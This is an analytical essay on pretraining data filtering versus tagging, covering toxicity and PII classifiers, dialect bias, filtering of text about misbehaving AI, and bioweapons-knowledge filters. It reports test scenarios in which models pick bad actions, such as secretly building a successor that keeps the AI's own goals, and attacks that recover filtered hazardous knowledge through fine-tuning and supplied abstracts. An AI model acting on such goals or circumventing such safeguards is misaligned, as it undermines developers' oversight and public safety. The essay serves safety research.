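The comparison is seriously flawed as a test of what a classifier error does under each scheme, because the two schemes started from the same scores but labelled different units at different thresholds.

In replies to readers of their post about the paper, Korbak and colleagues gave the proportions. Filtering kept the best-scoring 25% of documents, and the model went through them about four times to reach the full training budget. Tagging gave "good" to only about the safest 5% of sentences. (The 5% presumably refers to toxicity, since on the other tasks any sentence or line without a detection qualified.)

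The comparison set its toxicity threshold so low that a vicious sentence could hardly pass the filter, even in a long, mild document. Suppose one sentence scores 90% and every other sentence scores 0.05%, among the safest scores in the corpus. The document would need more than 3,200 sentences for its average to pass. The average document had only about 1,700 tokens, so one high-scoring sentence was enough to remove nearly any document, even if the sentence was harmless and Detoxify had scored it wrongly. The toxic text that remained must have been mostly text that Detoxify scored very low.

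The filter for personal information was looser. A document could contain several names or addresses and still be kept, so the filtered model learned to imitate some sentences that the scorer had correctly flagged. Tagging labeled each of those sentences "bad". A comparison of the two models therefore partly measures this difference in strictness.

Only the filtered model trained on repeated text, so any toxic document that slipped through was in its training data four times. Repeating a small, clean set can also hurt capability. In *Introspective X Training*, Cui, Lu and colleagues (2026) sorted mathematical text into five quality tiers and tagged it. They then continued training a 7.5-billion-parameter model on the top tier alone, the top two or the top three, for up to eight passes. Performance on two maths tests eventually got worse with the top tier alone, while models trained on the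 larger sets kept improving with the same amount of compute. All three versions had tags, and the aim was better mathematics, so this is evidence about discarding and repeating text more than about safety. It suggests that some of the capability lost to filtering in 2023 came from the shortage of text, which a developer with a larger pool could avoid.

Tagging also had the advantage of being applied to smaller units of text than filtering. Korbak and colleagues found that tokens worked substantially better in front of sentences or lines than in front of whole documents. They did not try filtering at that level, by cutting individual sentences or leaving them out of the loss.

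### Changing the threshold

Korbak and colleagues trained models at several threshold settings in both schemes and plotted each model's misbehaviour against its distance from GPT-3. Raising the threshold tagged fewer sentences as "good" or, under filtering, removed more documents. They tuned the learning rate and batch size separately for each setting, then chose settings by considering both measures together. The table above shows the settings they chose.

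This is a reasonable way to compare the best version of each scheme. It can't isolate the effect of errors, because changing the threshold reduces one kind of error by increasing the other and relabels only text that scores near the cut-off. An insult that Detoxify scores as completely safe is still labelled "good" at almost any threshold.

The chosen settings show that being stricter shrinks the training data under filtering but not under tagging. If the filter had kept only 5% of the documents, the model would have needed about 20 passes through them. If tagging marks only 5% of sentences as "good", the other 95% stay in training, so a developer can reserve the tag for a small, very safe set without running out of text.

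The drawback is that the "bad" tag has extremely low precision. Even if 4% of the sentences were toxic and every one of them got "bad", they would make up only about 4% of the text under that token. In the worked corpus, precision was 31% at the higher threshold and 11% at the lower one, and it was unclear whether tagging could tolerate a drop like that. Here, tagging evidently tolerated even lower precision. This fits the mixture formulas, in which the text under "good" depends on the contamination rate and not on the precision of the flags. The model had the same labels to learn from whether or not these count as errors, which is debatable because the developers were using "bad" to mean "not among the safest".

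The "bad" token also kept its meaning despite the weak contrast. Korbak and colleagues, asked what the models did after that token, replied that the models tended to write toxic text, but not always. They gave no rate and hadn't systematically compared the models' abilities under the two tokens.

If the "good" set is very small, the model also picks up whatever else those sentences have in common. Korbak and colleagues measured somewhat less varied output from the tagged models. Cui and colleagues saw a clearer case with computer code, where the top tier was only about 3.5% of the corpus and leaned towards stylistically narrow examples. Their model solved 36% of the problems in a standard programming test when asked for "high" quality, and 44.8% when asked for "medium-low".

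### Does the gap follow the scorers' accuracy?

The three scorers make very different errors. Pycodestyle is nearly exact for the rules it covers, because checking something like line length only requires counting. Detoxify's task depends on meaning, so it can miss an insult that has no rude words or flag a harmless sentence that contains a rude word.

Scrubadub is in between, and its biggest problem may be that it detects names and places rather than private information. In a sentence about Napoleon in Paris, for example, it would flag both names. A filter that removes documents dense with names will remove a lot of history and news, which may be part of why filtering for personal information moved the model so far from GPT-3.

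If wrong labels harm tagging less than filtering, tagging's advantage should be largest with Detoxify and smallest with pycodestyle. The misbehaviour results fit this loosely, since tagging did better than filtering on toxicity and personal information and worse on Python style. The capability results don't fit. Filtering's largest penalties in distance from GPT-3 were on personal information and Python style, and false positives can't explain much of the penalty on code because pycodestyle produces so few.

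The tasks also differ in other ways. One uses code instead of prose, the filter thresholds removed different kinds of documents, and the tagged code model could renew its "good" token on every line. Whether a line violates PEP 8 can also depend on earlier lines, which makes the line's tag harder to learn from. With only three tasks, I don't think the results can separate the effect of scorer accuracy from the effects of these other differences.

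### Scoring the output with the scorer that made the labels

Korbak and colleagues scored the samples with the same scorers that had labelled the training data. This is mostly harmless for Python style, because the scorer nearly defines the target. Of the three misbehaviour comparisons, Python is the only one that filtering won, and its result is the most trustworthy for this reason.

Detoxify's scores can overstate how much tagging reduces toxicity. Suppose an ordinary model writes 20 toxic samples in 1,000, and Detoxify recognises 14 of them but misses the other 6, which are euphemistic insults. If tagging prevents 13 of the 14 recognisable samples and none of the euphemistic ones, Detoxify will show a 93% reduction, from 14 to 1, while a careful reader will count a 65% reduction, from 20 to 7.

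It could be worse than that, depending on how Detoxify scores the toxic sentences it misses. Suppose euphemistic insults are 0.1% of all sentences. If Detoxify scores them like average harmless sentences, about 5% of them get the "good" token, and they remain 0.1% of the text under that token. If it scores all of them among the safest 5%, they make up 2% of the "good" text. A model that learned this text well would write euphemistic insults 20 times as often as the ordinary model, and its Detoxify score would still improve. The same mistake in a filter that keeps a quarter of the corpus could raise their share by at most a factor of four. A strict threshold helps exclude toxic sentences that get slightly elevated scores, but it can increase the share of those scored as very safe.

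The mathematics of the method makes the same point. In his doctoral thesis, Korbak (2024), in *Aligning language models with human preferences*, describes conditional training as approximating this distribution:

p(x | good) ∝ p(x) · p(good | x)

Here p(x) is the distribution of internet text and p(good | x) comes from the scorer. The model's target is therefore text that the scorer rates as good, which matches benign text only to the extent that the scorer is accurate. Testing with the same scorer measures how closely the model approached that target.

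This weakness affects the adversarial prompts twice, because the scorer both rates the responses and determines which prompts InstructGPT gets as examples for the next round. A prompt that reliably produces euphemistic insults gets a low score, so the search is unlikely to build on it.

It would help to score the output with a classifier that played no part in labeling the training data, as some later experiments did. In *Teaching Models to Understand (but not Generate) High-risk Data*, one classifier labels the toxic sentences and a different one, Google's Perspective API, scores the output. *Metadata Conditioning Accelerates Language Model Pre-training* used web addresses as tags, and its models wrote less toxic text, as measured by Detoxify, when the address of English Wikipedia came first. Even an independent classifier may make the same mistakes as the one used for labeling, since both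 often learn from similar comments. Human readers would be a better check on euphemisms.

### A comparison with the same cut-off

A second paper from 2023, *Adding Instructions during Pretraining* (Prabhumoye, Patwary and colleagues), removed some of these confounds. It cut its corpus into samples of 2,000 tokens and applied both schemes to these samples. The Perspective API gave 4.14% of them a toxicity score of at least 0.5. The filter replaced these with non-toxic samples, so training did not have to repeat a small set of remaining data. The tagging scheme put a plain-English instruction, such as a statement that the post is toxic, in front of 90% of the same toxic samples. It put the opposite instruction in front of 90% of the samples with scores below 0.1, and left samples with scores in between unmarked.

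They trained models with 357 million and 1.3 billion parameters and had them generate 25 continuations for each of about 100,000 sentence openings. They then measured the probability that at least one of the 25 would be toxic. Averaged over four training set-ups, filtering reduced this probability by 17%, and tagging reduced it by 61% when the non-toxic instruction preceded the prompt. Without the instruction, the reduction from tagging was 54 percentage points smaller, which would make tagging less effective than filtering.

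This is stronger evidence that tagging gives better behavioural control from the same classifier, but the two methods still used different score thresholds. The non-toxic instruction marked text with scores below 0.1, about a third of the corpus, while the filtered model learned from everything below 0.5. As in Korbak and colleagues' experiment, the tagged model could be prompted for the safest kind of text even though it had trained on the whole corpus. I think this is a real advantage of tagging for a developer, although it makes the comparison less useful for studying classifier errors.

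The instructions are also ordinary English, so the model may respond partly to what the words mean elsewhere in its training data. In the experiment with web addresses, putting the Wikipedia address first reduced toxicity even in a model trained without such tags, though by less. Prabhumoye and colleagues again scored the output with Perspective, the classifier that had labelled the data, and they cite a correlation of 0.97 between its scores and human judgements. This suggests that the scores are reliable for typical text, but an overall correlation can stay high even if the classifier misses nearly all of one rare kind of insult.

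### Later work and the missing experiment

Tagging spread quickly after these papers. Korbak and colleagues already cited Google's PaLM 2, which used control tokens on a fraction of its pretraining data, and Maini and colleagues later applied harm tags to web-scale data. Other researchers kept the toxic text without tagging it. *Teaching Models to Understand (but not Generate) High-risk Data* changes the loss on flagged words, for a reason Chen and colleagues also give: a tagged model still learns the harmful material.

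Li, Chen and colleagues (2025), in *When Bad Data Leads to Good Models*, deliberately added toxic text to pretraining data. They trained models with about a billion parameters on clean web text plus varying amounts of text from the forum 4chan, up to a quarter of the total. More 4chan text made the models more toxic before any adjustment, but also gave them a clearer internal representation of toxicity. When the researchers adjusted that representation during generation, models trained with a moderate amount of 4chan text became less toxic than models trained without any. The researchers report that this approach balanced low toxicity and general ability better than several other methods, including Prabhumoye and colleagues' tags.

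None of this work measures the effect of a wrong label under each scheme. Rathi and Radford flipped labels at known rates, but only under filtering. Cui and colleagues compared keeping text with discarding it, but used their labels unaltered. They found that tagging only mathematics and code worked about as well overall as tagging the whole mixture, and suggest that unreliable quality labels on general web pages had reduced the benefit. This hints at how label errors affect tagging, but the error rate was unknown and there was no matching filter for comparison. As of early December 2026, no published experiment appears to have flipped the same labels at known rates under both filtering and tagging.

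Python style would suit such an experiment because pycodestyle's labels are nearly exact. A researcher could flip a chosen share of them and know the true recall and false positive rate. One model would train with the flagged lines left out of the loss, and another with the same lines tagged "bad". Pycodestyle could then score both models' output without hiding the effects of the flipped labels. To imitate a systematic gap, the researcher could label every overlong line "good" and leave the other labels alone. The experiment would take little compute at the size of the 2023 models, but the results might not carry over to concepts like toxicity, which are much harder to learn than a formatting rule.

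## Filters meant to change behaviour: toxic text and writing about AI

Toxicity classifiers make systematic errors, and researchers have measured some of them on real corpora. *Challenges in Detoxifying Language Models* (2021) distinguishes two abilities a model can lose as a result: handling text about a group of people and handling text written by them, including text in their dialect.

The best-documented case of the second loss is C4, a widely used corpus of English web pages. Its developers deleted every page that contained any word from a list of "bad" words, which someone had compiled to keep a search engine from suggesting them. *Documenting Large Webtext Corpora* (2021) sorted 100,000 of the deleted pages into 50 groups by vocabulary, and only 31% fell into groups that were mainly sexual. Other groups covered medicine, science, law and politics. The paper also used a model trained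 on 60 million tweets to classify pages by variety of English. The word list had removed 42% of the pages assigned to African American English and 32% of those assigned to Hispanic-aligned English, compared with 6.2% for White-aligned English.

These are removal rates, not false positive rates, since nobody labelled the pages, and some of them must really have been abusive or pornographic. The dialect labels are also unreliable. Deas, Vente and colleagues (2025), in *Data Caricatures*, had three native speakers of African American Language read texts that the same dialect classifier had picked out of C4. They found features of the dialect in 45% of the texts to which the classifier gave a probability of 50–60%, but in only 23% of those above 90%. Many of the others were lists of search terms and artists' names, so the 42% removal rate may partly reflect pages that only mention rappers.

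The skew probably remains after this correction, because it also shows up in grammar. Deas and colleagues tracked 17 grammatical features of the dialect, and the word list made all of them rarer. Leaving out "is", as in "he running", was the most common feature before filtering and far less common afterwards. The remaining dialect text was therefore unrepresentative of the original. They also tested 16 automated filters for language, quality and toxicity, and most kept mainstream White English more often than the dialect.

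In *What Are They Filtering Out?*, Stranisci and Hardmeier (2026) ran seven filters over samples of Common Crawl, a public archive of web pages. Each sample contained about 128,000 mentions of people they could look up in a database. They use "post-colonial" for people with origins in formerly colonised countries, including minorities such as African Americans. The table shows the share of mentions that each of the five toxicity filters removed.

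| Filter | Western men | Post-colonial men | Western women | Post-colonial women |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| C4's word list | 2.3% | 1.6% | 4.2% | 3.0% |
| Hatebase word list | 0.4% | 0.6% | 0.5% | 0.9% |
| FastText classifier | 0.3% | 0.3% | 0.9% | 0.7% |
| profanity-check classifier | 0.21% | 0.22% | 0.89% | 0.52% |
| Perspective API | 0.11% | 0.11% | 0.13% | 0.11% |

Most of these filters remove women at two to four times the rate of men with similar origins. Some of this gap reflects intended filtering, since the most common occupation among the Western women removed was pornographic actor. Perspective shows almost no gap, but it flagged only 459 sentences at the threshold the study used.

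The classifiers also disagreed about what was harmful. Profanity-check flagged only 36% of the sentences that the FastText classifier flagged. When two toxicity classifiers overlap so little, the choice between them largely determines what content is targeted, and developers can disagree about which flags are false positives.

The skew affects the finished model. *Detoxifying Language Models Risks Marginalizing Minority Voices* (2021) found that detoxified models became worse at continuing text in African American English and tended to avoid both the dialect and mentions of minorities. It traces this to the labelled data behind toxicity classifiers, where both often happen to appear in text labelled "toxic".

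### The same skew under tags

Tagging wouldn't remove this skew, as the dialect example in the worked corpus showed. Deas and colleagues counted about 447,000 dialect documents among C4's 395 million before the word list was applied, and 281,000 among 365 million afterwards. If the developers had tagged the flagged pages instead of deleting them, the dialect would have made up about 0.55% of the text tagged "bad", seven times its share of the text tagged "good" (0.08%).

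With either filtering or the "good" token, a perfectly fitted model would write the dialect about a third less often than a model trained on all the data. A real tagged model might still understand a user who writes in the dialect better than a filtered model would, because it was trained on far more text in that dialect.

A separate threshold for dialect text could make the filter flag the same share of harmless documents in each dialect, but applying it requires knowing which documents are in the dialect. Native speakers disagree with three out of four of the dialect classifier's most confident labels, so it is a poor way to identify those documents.

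### What else goes with the toxic text

Filtering out toxic text would have a drawback even if the classifier were perfect. Longpre, Yauney and colleagues (2023), in *A Pretrainer's Guide to Training Data*, trained 1.5-billion-parameter models on versions of C4 built without the word list and filtered at five thresholds of Perspective's toxicity score. They also trained one on an "inverse" version, with the lowest-scoring text removed. The changes below are percentages relative to the model trained on all the text.

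| Documents removed | Data kept | Toxic output | Recognising toxicity | Answering questions |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Score above 0.95 | 98% | 0.0 | −0.7 | +0.2 |
| Score above 0.9 | 95% | −9.0 | −0.9 | −0.7 |
| Score above 0.7 | 86% | −23.8 | −1.6 | −1.2 |
| Score above 0.5 | 76% | −35.0 | −1.8 | −2.0 |
| Score above 0.3 | 61% | −52.1 | −5.2 | −2.7 |
| Score below 0.06 (inverse) | 92% | +15.6 | +1.4 | +1.7 |

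The filter works for a developer who wants less toxic output. The strictest threshold halved toxic output, although here too the same classifier scored both the training data and the output.

The strictly filtered model was worse at recognising toxic text even after fine-tuning on labelled examples of toxic and harmless text. Most of the drop in accuracy came from two rounds of DynaHate, a deliberately difficult set of hateful and harmless comments. Accuracy fell from 84.2% to 75.6% on the harder round, but by only about one percentage point on ToxiGen, a set of machine-written statements about minorities. Longpre and colleagues trained each model once, so differences of about a point could be due to chance. The overall pattern also appeared on the Pile, where the strictest filter cut toxic output by 31% and recognition by 2.7%.

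The drop in question-answering scores is harder to explain, because the questions have nothing to do with toxicity. Losing a quarter of the training text can't fully explain it, since a quality filter that kept 73% of C4 improved the same scores by 1.2%. The kind of text that scores as toxic may be part of the explanation. In C4, documents with high toxicity scores were 2.5 times as long as average and tended to score higher for quality than those with low toxicity scores. In the Pile, books had unusually high quality scores but also unusually high levels of profanity and sexual content, so a strict toxicity filter will remove many novels.

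Word lists are a less efficient way to reduce toxic output. C4's list removed 21% of the data and cut toxic output by about 26%, while filtering with Perspective at a threshold of 0.7 removed 14% and cut toxic output by 24%. The list therefore removed 1.5 times as much data for a similar reduction, though the comparison favours Perspective because it was also used to score the output.

### Why toxic text might make a model easier to steer

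Li and colleagues, who added 4chan posts to clean web text, propose a reason why removing toxic text could backfire. A network has to represent more concepts than its internal space has dimensions, so the directions that stand for different concepts overlap. They define the entanglement of a concept as its largest overlap with any other:

E(i) = max over j ≠ i of |v(i) · v(j)|

Here v(i) is the direction for concept i, scaled to length one. A value of 0 means the direction is independent of all the others, and 1 means it coincides with another or points exactly opposite. If toxicity overlaps heavily with something useful, pushing the model away from toxicity also damages the useful thing.

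They tested the idea on a toy network that had to represent 12 short sequences in four dimensions. Sequences that were rare in training were more entangled than the others, but their entanglement fell towards the others' level of about 0.8 as they became more frequent. On this account, a model trained on filtered text is trained on too little toxicity to develop a separate direction for the concept.

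The evidence from the full-sized models is less direct because Li and colleagues didn't measure entanglement in them. They trained linear classifiers to tell toxic statements from harmless ones, each using the activity of a single attention head, a component that moves information between tokens. In the model trained with 25% 4chan text, these classifiers were about one percentage point more accurate on average, with larger gains for some heads. That fits the explanation, but a model could also represent toxicity more clearly without reducing its overlap with other concepts.

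Steering shifts the activity of the 30 most informative attention heads away from toxicity while the model generates text. Without steering, the model trained on data with 10% 4chan text scored 49.5 for toxicity on a 100-point scale when continuing ToxiGen statements, and the clean model scored 41.4. Weak steering lowered the 4chan model's score to 16.3 but the clean model's only to 36.3, while raising prediction loss by nearly the same amount in both.

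The 4chan model's advantage shrinks and then disappears on a second set of prompts, which are sentence openings chosen because they tend to provoke toxic completions. With weak steering, the 4chan model scored 20.1 for toxicity and the clean model 24.8. The 4chan model with medium steering reached 14.3 at a loss of 2.85, and the clean model with strong steering reached 13.3 at a loss of 2.88, which is nearly the same trade-off. The 4chan model's advantage varied just as much across other kinds of later training. Preference training, which teaches a model to favour the better of two answers, reduced toxicity on the ToxiGen prompts to 27.5 with the 4chan text and 38.9 without it. Ordinary fine-tuning on example conversations gave 37.6 and 39.3.

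This doesn't justify using a classifier that misses toxic text. The best share of 4chan text was about 10% of the training data, while misses made up 0.1% of the passed text in the worked corpus. Misses are also a poor sample for learning what toxicity is, because they are the insults that a classifier fails to recognise. Li and colleagues chose their toxic text by source, without a classifier. The benefit also depends on someone applying the steering, which a developer who publishes the parameters can't ensure.

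Rathi and Radford asked a related question about medicine, namely whether a filtered model can still learn to refuse questions on the missing subject.

### When the target is a theme

A reader can usually point to the sentence that makes a text toxic. Tice and colleagues filtered for a less clearly defined category, writing about AI that might lead a model, when told that it is an AI, to expect itself to behave badly.

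Their word list flagged any document that contained certain terms, including "HAL 9000", "OpenAI" and "transformer", the name of the standard language-model design. It also flagged any document that contained both a word for an intelligent entity, such as "robot", and a negative word, such as "dangerous" or "kills", however far apart they were. It would flag a page that mentioned a robot vacuum cleaner and, ten paragraphs later, a dangerous dog, and it probably flagged pages about electrical transformers too. One document it did flag is a podcast transcript that advertises a free networking course and speculates about war with a rival human-like species.

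Tice and colleagues accepted such errors because they wanted few misses. They labelled 230 documents about AI or other non-human minds in conflict with people, and designed their word list to catch all 230 while removing less than 10% of the corpus. Because the list was designed to catch those documents, its 100% recall on them can't serve as an estimate of its recall on the web. Many of them came from AI safety forums or from pages containing science-fiction terms, which a word list finds easily. A story in which a machine betrays its owner would pass if it used none of the listed words. Tice and colleagues replaced the removed text by repeating text that had passed the filter, including any documents it had missed.

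They then trained models with 6.9 billion parameters on the filtered and unfiltered text. For other models, they added invented documents, about 1% of the total, in which AI systems behave badly or well. They tested the models on scenarios with two possible actions, such as building a successor loyal to the developers' goals or one that secretly keeps the AI's own goals. The invented documents covered the scenarios used for the main questions but not those used for the held-out ones. The table shows how often each model picked the bad action.

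| Training text | Raw model, main questions | Raw model, held-out questions | After assistant training, main questions |
|---|---|---|---|
| Unfiltered | 45% | 40% | 34% |
| Filtered | 31% | 22% | 28% |
| Unfiltered, plus bad examples | 51% | 40% | 21% |
| Unfiltered, plus good examples | 9% | 6% | 9% |
| Filtered, plus good examples | 4% | 4% | 7% |

This filter also reduced unwanted behaviour, with little loss of general ability. After assistant training, the average score across seven general-ability tests fell only from 49% to 48%, even though the filter must have removed many harmless science and software pages.

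It is less clear how much of the drop from 45% to 31% reflects a change in disposition. Each question appears in both orders, so a model that always picks the first option scores 50%. The unfiltered model favoured one position more than any other model did, so its 45% may partly reflect choosing by position instead of answering the question. On personality tests, the filtered model was closer to guessing than the unfiltered model and scored worse on traits such as narcissism. Tice and colleagues suggest that the filtered model had learned little about how an AI system should behave.

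Adding good examples worked far better than removing text. The comparison overstates the benefit of adding them, because the invented documents closely resembled the test, with about 2,800 for each main question. Even the held-out questions came from the same field. Fiction with kindly AI characters helped much less. The good examples also lowered general ability more than filtering did, to an average of 45% against 49% for the unfiltered model. Once the good examples were in the training data, filtering made little difference after assistant training.

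Many of the good examples describe an AI that considers deceiving someone and decides against it. The word list would flag almost any such document, because it mentions an AI alongside words like "deceives". That flag is correct if the filter is meant to catch writing about AI, but if it is meant to catch writing that makes models behave badly, the flag is a false positive on what may be the most useful text in the corpus. No threshold can fix this, because the list measures a document's subject and the developer cares about its effect on the model.

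A single missed page can matter a great deal when a filter targets a set of facts, because that page can contain all of them. When the target is a theme, one page hardly matters, but the balance of what gets through may matter a great deal. Suppose a corpus contains 8,000 documents in which AI behaves badly and 2,000 in which it behaves well. A filter that catches 90% of each leaves 800 and 200, the same four-to-one ratio as before. But if it catches 98% of the favourable documents, because company and research pages are full of listed terms, and only 85% of the unfavourable ones, because fiction is not, it leaves 40 favourable documents and 1,200 unfavourable ones. The ratio is then thirty to one, so the remaining text portrays AI much more negatively even though the filter removed most of the bad examples.

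Tice and colleagues didn't vary that ratio and the amount of hostile text separately, so it is unknown which of the two a model responds to. Timing also matters. Bad examples spread throughout training raised the rate of bad actions on the main questions only from 45% to 51%. When the researchers added them only in the last tenth of training, the raw model picked the bad action 67% of the time. A missed document may therefore do more harm near the end of training than near the beginning.

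Whether bad examples help after assistant training also depends on when in training they appear. The model trained on them throughout did better than the unfiltered one (21% against 34%), which resembles the pattern with 4chan text. The model trained on them only late did worse, at 42%.

Tice and colleagues fine-tuned each of the four main models on bad medical advice, risky financial advice or reckless sports tips, and all four began to give harmful answers on unrelated subjects. Neither the filter nor the good examples consistently prevented this.

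## Filters for weapons knowledge in 2025

Filtering should work better on hazardous science than on a theme, because a particular fact appears in a limited number of documents and a model that never reads them has few other ways to learn it. Two teams tested this in 2025 by training models from scratch with and without the flagged text. Chen and colleagues filtered text about chemical, biological, radiological and nuclear weapons. *Deep Ignorance*, from EleutherAI, the UK AI Security Institute and the University of Oxford, covers only biology but reports far more about its filter's mistakes.

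### A word list and a second opinion

*Deep Ignorance* targets the knowledge tested by WMDP, not weapon designs. WMDP is a public set of multiple-choice questions about biology that is related to bioweapons but fairly harmless in itself. The experts who wrote the questions also released 24,453 scientific papers on the same subjects.

The team built the word list by having a language model extract technical terms from 15,231 of these papers and then judge which terms were relevant to biological risk. They kept a term only if at least 40% of its occurrences were in hazardous papers, with the rest in general biology papers. The final list had about 6,000 terms, and the filter flagged any document that contained at least two of them.

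The second stage was a small language model, fine-tuned on about 198,000 labelled documents. It scored each flagged document in chunks and confirmed the flag if any chunk scored above 0.0105 on a scale from 0 to 1. At this threshold, the filter removed about 5% of the data in the last phase of training. Long documents had more chances to be removed because they contained more chunks.

All the models had 6.9 billion parameters and trained on 550 billion tokens. The last 50 billion contained much more science than the rest. For the two main filtered models, the team filtered the first 500 billion tokens with the word list alone. For the last 50 billion, it continued with the word list alone for one model and added the classifier for the other. For the second model, the team replaced the removed documents with ones that the list had flagged and the classifier had cleared. These replacements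 kept plenty of ordinary biology in the data, but they are also where documents that the filter missed are most likely to be, since each contained at least two of the listed terms.

### Where the 44% comes from

The *Deep Ignorance* word list had 44% precision at 98% recall, and on its own it removed 8.42% of the pretraining documents. Shilov and colleagues attribute this precision and recall to the classifier, and say they led to the removal of over 8% of the training data. Both were measured on a labelled test set that did not resemble the web.

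About 36% of the test documents were target content, so a precision of 44% means that the list flagged roughly 69% of the benign documents. That rate is less alarming than it sounds because the benign documents were mostly general biology papers, rewrites of such papers, and web pages that the list had already flagged.

A better estimate for the web comes from the classifier's training data. Llama 3.3 70B reviewed about 75,000 web documents that the word list had flagged and labelled only 11% as target content. It was told to count borderline cases as target content and to lean the same way on technical text about COVID, so the true share may be lower.

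If that share holds for the whole corpus, the 34.5 million documents that the list removed included about 3.9 million target documents and 30.6 million benign ones. The false positive rate would be about 7.5%. This happens to be close to the result at the lower threshold in the worked corpus, which had 98% recall, an 8% false positive rate and 11% precision.

The 98% recall is harder to trust. Most of the target documents in the test set were papers like the ones the list came from, or language-model rewrites of them as lectures, articles and exams. The only ordinary web pages were ones the list had already flagged, so the test couldn't detect web pages that the list had missed. If recall on the web was 98%, about 80,000 target documents got through. A forum post that describes a technique without its technical vocabulary would also get through, and nobody has counted those. *Deep Ignorance*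 reports no measurement of either error on the real corpus, because labelling enough of it would be too hard. The team inferred from the finished models' low test scores that recall was high enough.

### Scores at three levels of strictness

The team tested hazardous knowledge with ordinary multiple-choice questions and with a version in which the model never saw the options together. For that version, the team measured the probability the model assigned to each answer separately and counted the most probable as its choice. Guessing scores 25% on both tests. The table uses the results published with EleutherAI's *deep-ignorance-unfiltered*, including those for a much more lenient filter, which applied the classifier throughout training with a threshold of 0.5.

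| Filter | Documents removed, main phase | Documents removed, last phase | Multiple choice | Answers scored separately | General ability |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| None | 0% | 0% | 43.0% | 36.3% | 56.1% |
| List and classifier, threshold 0.5 | 0.94% | 2.02% | 38.0% | 29.4% | 55.8% |
| List, with classifier added in last phase | 8.42% | 4.96% | 34.0% | 26.8% | 57.9% |
| List alone | 8.42% | 9.36% | 35.4% | 24.4% | 55.5% |

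The two strict filters brought scores on the second test close to chance. The difference between the two filters' scores is too small to interpret, since each hazardous-knowledge score has a sampling error of about 1.5 points and the team trained one model per filter.

The lenient filter removed 0.94% of the documents in the main phase, close to the 0.96% estimated to be target content from Llama's labels. If it had removed exactly the right documents, the strict filters would have gained nothing by removing nine times as many. But the model trained with the lenient filter kept about 40% of the unfiltered model's margin over chance on the second test, compared with 16% or less for the strict filters. Either the classifier missed many target documents at a threshold of 0.5, or the model also learned some of the tested facts from documents that Llama labeled benign.

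Filtering hardly changed general ability. The apparent gain in the third row comes almost entirely from a test of predicting the last word of a passage. The unfiltered model's score on that test fell from 63% to 47% during the last phase of training. On a broad exam covering 57 subjects, the model trained on data filtered with the list alone scored 43.2%, compared with 44.9% for the unfiltered model. Some of that drop is intended, because the exam includes virology.

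### Fine-tuning and answers in the prompt

The team then tried to restore the knowledge by fine-tuning the filtered models on the hazardous papers for 10,000 steps, or about 305 million tokens. Scores rose but stayed noticeably below the unfiltered model's. In a post about *Deep Ignorance*, EleutherAI calls this resistance rather than robustness, since enough good data would eventually teach any model the subject. The team hopes that attackers will find such data hard to get. Creating the WMDP questions and papers cost over $200,000.

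Fine-tuning on Wikipedia articles is a better test of whether a model already had the knowledge, because the articles contain almost nothing about the filtered topic. This fine-tuning didn't change the filtered models' scores. The team also tested circuit breaking, a method applied after pretraining that scrambles a model's internal activity when it processes hazardous material. An unfiltered model with this safeguard at first scored about as low as the filtered ones, but its score rose quickly during the same fine-tuning, which shows that the knowledge was still in its parameters.

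Filtering was much less effective when the prompt contained the missing information. The team had Claude 3.7 Sonnet write 1,000 questions from the abstracts of hazardous papers. The filtered models did little better than chance without the abstracts, but came close to the unfiltered model when the prompt included them. Adding circuit breaking to the filtered models prevented this improvement, but no combination of safeguards worked when an attacker both fine-tuned the model and supplied the abstract.

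In 2025 the team played this problem down in a footnote, arguing that anyone with a search tool could find the information without a model. O'Brien, who led the filtering work, has since changed his mind. In *Kyle O'Brien's Shortform* (2026), he worries that the paper gave "a too rosy picture" and calls filtering alone insufficient for models with public parameters, because models have become much more useful to people who already have the relevant information.

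How well filtering works also depends on its goal. The team attacked two models from Maini and colleagues, one trained on data filtered to remove toxic and harmful text, and measured how often they complied with harmful requests. The filtered model resisted fine-tuning only slightly better than the unfiltered one and was considerably more vulnerable to prompts containing examples of compliance. *Deep Ignorance* suggests that filtering works for precise facts found in a small part of the corpus, but not for tendencies such as rudeness or willingness to help, which a model can show without any specific knowledge. The test is weak because the models had only 1.7 billion parameters, but the results fit the distinction between keeping knowledge out of a model and controlling its behaviour.

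### What the remaining points could mean

The model trained on data filtered with the list alone scored 35.4% on multiple-choice questions, ten points above chance. It might have learned the answers from documents the filter missed, worked them out from biology the filter permitted, or picked them without the relevant knowledge.

There is good evidence for the last of these. Always choosing the longest answer scores 46% on the full set of WMDP biology questions. Three language models that saw only the answer options scored between 50% and 55%. The team removed the 405 questions that all three got right this way, about a third of the total, before calculating the multiple-choice scores in the table. On the removed questions, the filtered models still scored 49% and 57%.

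Removing them probably didn't get rid of every clue. The model that scored 35.4% with the answer options shown scored 24.4% without them. In EleutherAI's results, the unfiltered model also gained 4.7 points on multiple choice during the last phase of training, which included many question-and-answer examples, but only 0.3 points when the team scored the answers separately. It seems to have become better at taking tests without learning much more hazardous biology.

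The team unexpectedly found further evidence when it tried to teach the models false biology. It had Claude rewrite the hazardous papers with wrong facts and added the results to the last phase of training. Filtered models trained on this material often scored higher on the hazardous questions. Since the wrong facts shouldn't have taught the models the right answers, the team suspects that familiarity with the vocabulary helped the models exploit clues in the questions.

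A near-chance score on the harder test therefore suggests that the documents the filter missed taught the model little of what WMDP tests, but it doesn't prove this. Even the unfiltered model scored only 36.3% on this test, so the test may not detect facts that a model has learned weakly. A larger model might also learn more from the same missed documents. Later experiments varied the amount of missed text to measure its effect directly.

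Inference from permitted science is the hardest explanation to test. A reader who replied to O'Brien argued that a model with a good general knowledge of chemistry and physics might reconstruct dangerous knowledge if someone asked for it indirectly, and that only crippling the model's general ability would prevent this. Most WMDP questions are about particular findings, such as which mutations researchers observed in a certain virus, and a model could work out few of these from general principles. Low scores on them are therefore little evidence of whether a much stronger model could design something from the biology it was allowed to learn. The questions with abstracts don't test this either, because the answer was in the passage.

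### Anthropic's filter

Chen and colleagues compared several kinds of classifier. A prompted Claude 3.5 Sonnet judged documents against written rules. A much smaller model learned the task from labelled examples. Another method used two language models, one specialised in harmful text, and flagged documents that the specialised model predicted much better than the ordinary one. The methods that needed the least compute looked at pairs of words or counted names from a list of dangerous substances and other entities.

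They compared most of these by F1 score, which is high only if precision and recall are both high:

F1 = 2 × precision × recall / (precision + recall)

The prompted Sonnet scored 0.96 and the small fine-tuned model 0.94. Claude wrote the test documents, answering WMDP questions for the harmful ones and ordinary science questions for the harmless ones. Like the figures for the word list, these scores don't carry over to the web. If half the test documents were harmful and the small model had 94% precision and recall, its false positive rate would be 6%. With the same error rates, its precision would be about 14% on a corpus with 1% target content.

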